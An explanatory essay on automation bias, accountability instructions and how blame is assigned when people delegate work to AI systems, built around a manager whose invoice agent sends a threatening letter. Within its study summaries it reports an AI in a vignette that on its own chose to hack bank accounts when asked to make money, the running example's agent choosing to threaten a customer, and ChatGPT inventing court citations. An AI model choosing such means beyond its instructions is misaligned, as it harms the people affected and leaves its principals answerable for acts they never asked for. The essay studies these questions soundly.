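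People who use an automated aid make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not report it. They make an error of commission when they follow the aid's wrong instruction even though better information contradicts it. The manager would make an error of commission if the agent listed a paid invoice as unpaid and she approved the letter without checking the bank statement on her desk.

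Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied both errors in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using a simulated flight. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on related experiments, describes the task. Students use a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for their own aircraft. At the same time, they watch a map and press a button whenever the aircraft passes a waypoint, and watch gauges and press another button when one enters its red zone. An automated monitoring aid announces these events and recommends what to do. The students know that the aid sometimes fails and that the gauges and map are always right.

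One experiment in the NASA report shows how strongly people rely on such an aid when nobody has made them accountable. It involved 100 events and 80 students, half of whom had the aid. The aid failed to announce six of the events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, and only one student never did.

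In the 2000 experiment, the researchers held different groups of students accountable for their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, how quickly they responded or how well they tracked the target. Another group was not accountable for anything. Students accountable for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have the same benefit.

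This makes sense, because someone who has to justify her tracking will watch the target, while someone who has to justify her speed can save time by doing what the aid recommends. The director could make the same mistake by holding the manager accountable for how many invoices she clears by Friday. She might feel very responsible for that number and still approve the letters unread.

It is less clear whether accountability made the students feel more responsible for their errors. They may have checked the gauges because they cared about getting the answer right, or because they did not want to look foolish afterwards. *Check the box!* (2023), a study of hiring decisions, also cites the 2000 paper as saying that people in experiments expect to be evaluated anyway, so even a group that isn't held accountable may feel somewhat accountable.

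In simulated flights with similar traps, however, *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did behave differently. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, an earlier paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), reported that students and pilots who saw themselves as accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

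The pilots may already have felt so responsible for their aircraft that an experimenter's instruction could add little. This would fit with the difference between feeling accountable and being told that one is. But the researchers chose to compare the pilots this way after seeing the data, and the comparison can't show that feeling accountable made anyone more careful. Careful pilots may instead be more likely to say that they feel accountable.

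### Telling users that the decision is theirs

*Check the box!* tested an instruction that a real employer might give. Ninety-three people, most of them psychology students, played recruiters and chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. They used what they were told was a system for assessing applicants. For each job, the system overrated two applicants and underrated one. Participants could discover these mistakes only by opening the pages behind the overview.

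All participants read a description of the system. One group also read that such systems can make errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. Another group read that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision, and that participants were therefore obliged to verify the system's assessment. This group also read, "You are responsible for the selection decision", and that they would be asked about their reasoning afterwards.

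| Instruction | Agreement with the responsibility statement (1 to 5) | Detailed pages opened, first job | Correct choices out of five, first and second job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 2.64 | 8.3 | 4.10 and 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 2.70 | 15.2 | 4.39 and 4.39 |
| Told they were responsible | 3.50 | 10.5 | 4.16 and 4.19 |

People who read about their responsibility agreed more strongly with the responsibility statement than the other two groups, but they did not check significantly more than people given only a description. The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking but did not make people feel more responsible. Neither instruction led to significantly better choices, but there was little room for improvement because every group chose, on average, more than four of the five best applicants.

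The rating is a poor measure of felt responsibility, so this may not be the rare case it appears to be, in which an instruction raised felt responsibility but left behaviour unchanged. Participants rated how far they agreed that they had checked the system's assessment because the data protection law made them feel responsible for the choice. A participant who had never read about the law had no reason to agree, even if she felt entirely responsible. The statement also includes a claim to have checked the system, and people who had just read that they were obliged to check may have agreed partly because they knew it was the right answer.

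The instruction also combined things that the three approaches in the invoice case keep separate. It told people they were responsible, mentioned a legal duty and said they would have to explain themselves. We can't tell which of these raised the ratings. The instruction didn't tell people that the system made mistakes, so they may have accepted responsibility for the decision and seen little reason to doubt the ranking. If the director tells the manager that she is responsible for the letters, he should probably add that the ledger is often a week behind.

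Expecting an interview can affect people's behaviour without raising their ratings of how prepared they feel to justify their decisions. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) had 40 people play a simulation in which they could share resources with a software agent. Half expected an interview about the game afterwards, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their own and the agent's scores. The title of the journal version, *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), indicates that the people expecting an interview shared more. The groups did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions.

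Wilkins used this rating to measure how accountable people felt, but someone who dreads an interview may feel badly prepared for it. The groups also differed in whether they thought anyone was recording the game, so people may have behaved differently because they felt watched. A log of the manager's clicks could have the same effect even if nobody asked her to explain them. With eleven measures and only 40 people, some of the differences could also be due to chance.

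### Making people write down their reasons

An employer can also demand the justification at the moment of decision. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this in a university data science course. Students had 20 minutes to write a proposal for a data analysis. A language model, GPT-4.1, then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had arranged for four of these to be flawed. One introduced a dubious theory with invented references, one recommended irrelevant data, one drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and one suggested a structure that did not suit a proposal.

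The main comparison included 129 students. Some only chose which suggestions to accept, while the others also had to write down why they accepted or rejected them.

| | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Students only chose | 65% | 81% |
| Students had to justify each choice | 41% | 86% |

Students who had to justify themselves accepted as many sound suggestions as before, so the requirement did not simply make them more suspicious of everything. But they still accepted two out of five flawed suggestions. The researchers read the justifications and found that many were superficial, and that some students lacked the knowledge to recognise the flaws.

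The requirement changed students' decisions, but Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot identify why. Having to write a reason slows a person down and makes her look for one. It may also make her think about who will read it. The study's research questions were about which suggestions students accepted and how they evaluated them. We therefore can't infer that the students felt more responsible for their proposals.

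If the manager had to write a sentence about each letter, she might start with "The ledger shows that he is forty days late" and wonder how recent the ledger is. By the tenth letter, she might just write "overdue". Giving written reasons could become a habit, just as clicking through routine approval prompts does. The experiment covered only eight suggestions in one session, which may be too few to show this effect.

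In these experiments, the flight aid, the hiring system and the writing tool gave advice, and a person then acted on it. None of the experiments asked people to answer for something an AI agent had done on their instructions. An accountability instruction may work differently when the agent acts out of sight, particularly if people can check what they told the agent to do but not what it did.

### Does a signature commit the signer?

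Forms usually ask people to sign at the end. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) argued in *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* that this is too late, because people who have lied on a form may already have found an excuse. Signing first should remind them of their own standards before they are tempted. In one experiment, people solved puzzles for money and reported their earnings on a mock tax form. The paper reported that 37% of those who signed at the top overstated their earnings, compared with 79% who signed at the bottom and 64% who did not sign. In a second dataset, from a car insurance company, customers who signed first reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the end.

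Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), a team that included all five original authors, tested the same idea in five experiments with 4,559 people and repeated the tax experiment with another 1,235. Signing first had no effect on honesty in any of the six experiments. In 2021, the blog Data Colada published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

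The replications tested where people sign, so they do not show that signing has no effect. The form of the signature may also matter. *What's in a name?* (Chou, 2015) found in a series of experiments that people who signed electronically, for example by ticking a box or entering a PIN, cheated more than people who signed by hand. Chou suggests that an electronic signature gives people a weaker sense of being personally present in the document. If so, a name that appears automatically when the manager clicks "approve" should have even less effect, because she does not write anything. Since the earlier finding failed to replicate, other researchers should repeat these experiments before anyone designs a sign-off around them.

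The position of a signature does not make people more honest, but the wording they sign may. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld et al., 2024) tested 21 honesty promises in a tax game with 21,506 people. Ten of the promises raised tax compliance significantly, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven did not.

These studies are about lying, but the manager's usual problem is that she doesn't look. A promise could still help if it turned the failure to look into a lie. She can click "approve" without claiming to have read anything. If the button were labelled "I have checked that this customer has not paid", clicking it without checking would be making a false statement, and some people who don't mind skimming a letter might hesitate to do that. A customer or the manager's director could also blame her for that specific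 statement, and none of the experiments shows how much of the effect would come from fear of that blame.

### Oversight rules and professional signatures

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, so an agent that chases a company's invoices would probably not be covered. The people who oversee a system must be able to:

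- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
- interrupt it, for example with a stop button.

Article 26 separately requires the organisation that uses the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not apply yet. According to the *National Law Review*'s article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

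Article 14 mostly covers what the overseer can do. It does not require her to feel responsible or, in most cases, to sign anything. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising people at a distance by their faces. Two people must normally verify and confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, and the system's log must identify them.

Evidence from the flight simulator is discouraging for rules that require a second person to sign off. *Check the box!* describes another study by Skitka and colleagues in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. However, the crews worked together, while the Act requires separate checks, which should make it harder for each person to rely on the other. In the same study, people who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the automation's output did better than people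 who were only prompted to verify it, which supports the Act's emphasis on awareness.

American federal courts have a much older sign-off rule. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every filing, and by presenting it to the court she certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer researched a filing with ChatGPT and cited court decisions it had invented. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague signed the filing, and did not check whether the cases existed. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must still make sure their filings are accurate.

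The colleague was answerable for what he signed, but signing didn't make him check it, and the fear of blame came only with the penalty. After the case became public, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers appearing before him to certify at the start of a case either that they would not use generative AI to draft filings or that a person would check anything it wrote against print sources or traditional legal databases. This certification is close to the specific promise suggested for the manager's button. But lawyers made it only once, perhaps months before filing a particular document, and might have forgotten it by then.

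Ben Green (2022) has a more basic objection to such rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policies and argued that they assume people can reliably oversee an algorithm, although the evidence suggests that people often miss its mistakes and overrule it when it is right. He concludes that the policies can make things worse, because the promise of human review makes a faulty system look acceptable. Agencies and vendors can then blame the reviewer when the system causes harm, whether or not the review was real.

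Some instructions can improve review. Students in the flight simulator made fewer errors when they had to answer for accuracy, and Tao's students accepted fewer flawed suggestions when they had to give reasons. These results support only rules that someone has tested, and the remaining error rate could still be too high. Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm before it does so, to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and to submit the justification and evidence to public review. He does not propose removing people from decisions.

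A director could run the same test on a small scale before relying on the manager's sign-off. He could add a few letters addressed to customers who have already paid, make sure they aren't sent, and see how many she catches from the information on her screen. *Check the box!* similarly recommends programming deliberate errors into a system and pointing them out when people miss them. If she caught only one in five, he would need to give her more time, better information or fewer letters, because signing the form would not help her spot the other four.

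## Does the delegator's feeling match the responsibility that others assign?

If the manager approves a threatening letter to a customer who has already paid, the customer and the director will each judge how much she is to blame. They may hold her more or less responsible than she feels.

One reason for a mismatch is that other people judge the delegator knowing how things turned out. Once the customer has shown that he paid, he may think somebody should obviously have caught the mistake, while the manager remembers that nothing on her screen looked wrong. The letter may also feel remote to her if she typed one sentence and went to bed, but the customer sees her name at the foot of it. She also has a self-image to protect, which he has no need to do for her. This could lead her to play down her part, though a manager who prides herself on running a careful office might exaggerate it.

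### Sharing a mistake with an AI system

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people. The experiments used short stories about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system. An audit found that the team had made a mistake, but the story did not say which of the two had caused it. Participants rated the employee's share of the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100. Some imagined being the employee, while others judged someone else in that role.

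| The team's mistake | Whom participants judged | Employee's score with an AI partner | Employee's score with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified client information | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Loans that clients could not repay | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discriminatory lending (fourth experiment) | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 |
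| Discriminatory lending (fourth experiment) | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |

The employee's score was higher with an AI partner in every comparison. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI system as limited by its instructions and guardrails, and so assume that the human was the one free to question or overrule the other. In the second experiment, participants did see the human as more autonomous than the AI. Statistically, this accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points that an AI partner added to the employee's score. But the researchers measured perceived autonomy without varying it, and they asked about it after asking about responsibility, so participants may have adjusted their answers about autonomy to match their answers about responsibility.

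The fourth experiment compared felt with attributed responsibility most directly, because the same story was about either "you" or an employee called Jo. Participants held Jo more responsible than themselves, by 8.5 points when the partner was an AI and 9.8 points when the partner was human. Hindsight and first-hand experience cannot explain the difference, because both groups had read the same account and neither had done the work. People may have rated themselves as less responsible to protect their self-image, even though the mistake was imaginary.

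The researchers think participants had no good reason to favour either partner and should have split the responsibility evenly. But someone who believes that a program cannot be responsible for anything has a reason to assign it all to the employee. Participants also could not use the slider to assign responsibility to the bank or the company that built the AI system. A high score could therefore mean that the AI seemed unable to bear responsibility, not that the employee seemed especially guilty.

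It is also unclear whether people feel this way about things they have really done. Kirchkamp and Strobel's dictators made real choices about money, and they reported feeling about as responsible with a computer partner as with a human one. None of the stories had an employee working alone, so the results don't show that people feel more responsible when they use an AI system than when they do the job themselves.

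### When the AI chooses the illegal means

The pattern looks different in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), where participants read about Henry Brown, who asked a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decided by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. The 50 people in the first experiment rated the AI's blame at 78.4 out of 100 and Brown's at 45. They also thought the AI was more of a cause of the losses than Brown and better able to foresee them.

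A second experiment, with about 54 people in each group, varied how much Brown had decided.

| What Brown did | What the AI decided | Brown's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to get money by hacking the bank | Only how to break in | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Asked the AI to make money quickly | To hack the bank | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Mentioned that he needed money for a political campaign | To seek money and to hack the bank | 49.4 | 73.2 |

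Participants blamed Brown much more when he named the crime. Surprisingly, they blamed him as much for mentioning his plans as for asking the AI to make money. People may be reluctant to give anyone in such a story a score near zero, so a score of 49 does not necessarily mean they thought he was half to blame.

Blame also depended on who else appeared in the story. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests, participants rated Brown as less of a cause, even though in this version he had also left the system unsupervised. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. In another version, the AI consisted of a language model that made the plan and a separate tool that carried it out. Brown's blame rating for the harmless request was 28.2 in this version, compared with 49.7 when the AI was a single system. An incident report that lists every component of the manager's agent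 might therefore make her look less guilty than one that mentions only "the AI", even if her part was the same.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Nobody knew who had made the mistake in the bank team, whereas readers of the hacking story knew that the AI had chosen to commit a crime Brown had not asked for. The loan employee also had a professional duty to get the decisions right, while Brown was an ordinary user.

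The studies also used different scales. Nyilasy and colleagues made people give one partner less responsibility if they gave the other more, whereas Carro and Lagnado's participants could blame both heavily. But this can't be the whole explanation. Brown's share of the combined blame for him and the AI was about 40% when he made the harmless request and 65% when he ordered the hacking. Only the second figure is close to what onlookers gave the loan employee with an AI partner.

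The two papers also made different comparisons. One compared a human who had an AI partner with a human who had a human partner, while the other compared a human user with the AI he was using. People could blame an AI more than its user and still blame that user more than they would if he had given the same request to a person.

A third experiment by Carro and Lagnado gives some support for this reading. They swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a man to make money and the man decided to hack the bank. Participants rated his blame at about 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same decision. They rated the AI's blame for making the harmless request at about 26, compared with about 50 for Brown. In both roles, participants blamed the human more than the AI. But neither paper tested a person asking another person to make money, which is the comparison needed to settle the question.

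The manager's case partly resembles both stories. Her agent chose to threaten the customer, as Brown's AI chose to hack the bank. But like the loan employee, she was doing her job, and the customer may not know whether she or the agent chose the threat. If he learns that she only asked the agent to chase the invoices, he may shift some of the blame to it. If he learns only that she "used AI", he may blame her more than if a colleague had helped.

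### Does a machine protect the delegator from punishment?

People can blame someone on a questionnaire without giving anything up, so it is useful to know whether they also penalise a delegator. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier and colleagues had 149 participants at a German university solve ten picture puzzles. Each then chose whether another participant's bonus should depend on the chooser's own answers or on an agent's. For some the agent was another person, and for others an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The computer picked one answer at random, and the other participant received the bonus only if that answer was correct.

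The people who stood to gain or lose the bonus could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4. They decided in advance what to do in each possible case.

| Whose answers counted | Average change in pay after a correct answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The chooser's own, with a machine available | +€2.38 | +€0.85 |
| The machine's | +€2.70 | +€1.30 |
| The chooser's own, with a person available | +€2.03 | +€0.73 |
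| Another person's | +€2.09 | +€0.83 |

After a wrong answer, people who had relied on the machine got 44 cents more than people who had relied on themselves, a difference that was just statistically significant. People who had relied on another person got only 10 cents more, which was not significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that it is easier to avoid punishment by delegating to a machine than to a person, but they did not test whether the 44-cent gain was reliably larger than the 10-cent gain. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that delegating to a machine reduces punishment, but much weaker evidence that it does so more than delegating to a person. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, dictators also avoided a good deal of punishment by delegating to people.

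Luck affected the amounts participants set more than delegation did. Someone who relied on the machine got €1.40 less if its answer was wrong, although she had made the same choice either way and could not influence which answer it picked. Participants therefore judged the delegator partly by the outcome. They set the amounts before they knew whether they had lost anything, so annoyance at an actual loss cannot explain this.

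People don't always punish someone more when they consider that person more responsible. *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) reports that people held selfish decision-makers who had followed an AI's advice more responsible than those who had followed a human's, but did not punish them more. Likewise, the customer might consider the manager more responsible because she used an agent, but ask for the same apology.

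### The responsibility gap

None of these ratings shows how responsible the manager really is. Onlookers can be unfair, and she can be too easy or too hard on herself. According to one well-known argument, there may be nobody who deserves the blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the link between responsibility and control:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible only if she had control, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
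2. The operator of an ordinary machine has control, because the manual tells her what it will do. She accepts responsibility when she switches it on. If it does something else because of a defect, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict or control everything it does.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what they could not control.

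One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office building and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted itself since leaving the factory. Matthias adds that society can't do without such machines, so it can't close the responsibility gap by banning them.

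The manager's agent may not learn anything from one night to the next. The argument still applies if she can't predict what it will do with her ledger.

The usual reply is that the delegator is responsible for the decision to delegate. The manager could not predict this letter, but she may have known the ledger was often out of date and the agent sometimes wrote harsh letters. She could have waited for the ledger to be updated or told the agent not to mention court. Control over the risk can be enough to make her responsible for taking it. Matthias comes close to accepting this in a footnote, where he says the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such a lift without proper warnings. He treats that as a separate point, but it may be the main point in the manager's case.

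The reply only partly closes the gap. If the risk was small and she took sensible precautions, she did nothing wrong by delegating. The reply is even weaker if the director made her use the agent. There may then be nobody who deserves blame for a harmful letter.

That is less alarming than it sounds, because some ordinary accidents are nobody's fault either. Matthias mentions insurance as a way for society to share the cost of such accidents. The company can apologise to the customer and pay for any damage without first finding someone to blame. The more serious danger is that people will insist on blaming someone even when nobody is at fault.

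### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can take the blame when an automated system fails, even though she had little control over it. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the system at the expense of the nearest human.

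Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also ignored earlier trouble with the filters that set off the accident. Newspapers still reported that human error was the main cause.

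Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that the blame did not also reach the people who had designed the control room or run the plant badly. Her argument rests on a few famous accidents and the news coverage of them, so it can't show how often this happens. Carro and Lagnado's readers did hold the negligent developer responsible, and they judged the user less harshly once they knew about the developer. Perhaps onlookers blame the nearest person mainly when nobody tells them about the others.

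A customer who receives a letter with the manager's name on it is in that position. As Green warned, a sign-off rule could make things worse by giving the director a signature to point to.

### Regret without fault

Even if the manager really was blameless, it would be strange if she felt the same about the letter as a stranger who read about it in the newspaper. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of a lorry driver who is sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed when he kills a child who runs out in front of him. Williams called what the driver feels "agent-regret". *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) defines it as distress about the bad consequences of an act for which one is causally but not morally responsible.

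*Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* distinguishes this feeling from guilt, which is a response to having done wrong. The driver regrets what *he* did but recognises that he was not at fault. Sussman's question arises because the feeling resembles self-reproach, which seems irrational when one has done nothing wrong. A possible answer is that the driver makes no mistake so long as he doesn't conclude that he is guilty. He did kill the child, and he may rightly want to say something to the parents that a bystander has no reason to say.

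However, the driver was at the wheel, while the manager was asleep, and it is debatable whether agent-regret extends to a case like hers. *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck* cites Enoch's suggestion that people often feel something like it when their country or someone they love does something terrible. The manager is more closely connected to the letter than that, because her instruction set the agent to work. Agent-regret therefore seems fitting for her even if nobody could fairly blame her.

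### What the manager ought to feel

How far she should go beyond regret depends on what she knew and what she could have done.

| Her knowledge and control | What she answers for | What she ought to feel |
|---|---|---|
| **Low:** the ledger is normally up to date, the agent has never threatened anyone, and she cannot see or stop the letter | Using the agent, which was reasonable | Agent-regret, and a wish to apologise |
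| **Partial:** she knows that the ledger runs a week behind, but the approval screen shows only the letter, and fifty more are waiting | Letting the agent work from an old ledger, if that was her choice | Some guilt about the arrangement, and agent-regret about this customer |
| **High:** the screen shows the letter and the customer's payment, she has time to read both, and nothing goes out until she approves | Sending this letter | Guilt |

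Making the delegator feel more responsible is an improvement only if she felt too little responsibility before, though designers sometimes treat it as an improvement in itself. With high knowledge and control, she might approve the letter and still think of it as the agent's doing. She ought to feel that sending it was her decision, because she had the facts in front of her and could have stopped it. The button suggested earlier, which says "I have checked that this customer has not paid", could correct that error.

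If she had no access to the payment records, the same button might make her feel guilty about a mistake she could not have found. Similarly, the drone supervisors who had several useless options felt more responsible for a crash they could not have prevented.

When a person has only partial knowledge and control, it matters what the designer changes. Adding her name to the letter would make her easier to blame without helping her catch the mistake. Showing her the latest bank payments and cutting the queue from fifty letters to five would give her a real chance to catch it. She might then feel more responsible, and she would be right to, because she would have more control.

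A survey of how responsible users feel would not show which of these designs they were using. If the average rose from 40 to 70 out of 100, the designer would still need to find out whether users could have recognised a bad letter and stopped it. If the manager takes the blame for every wrong letter, the director has little reason to get the ledger updated, and she would bear the guilt for his decision to save money on bank access and staff. He may still be tempted not to ask whether she could have stopped the letters, since a manager who feels guilty about everything might check more carefully.
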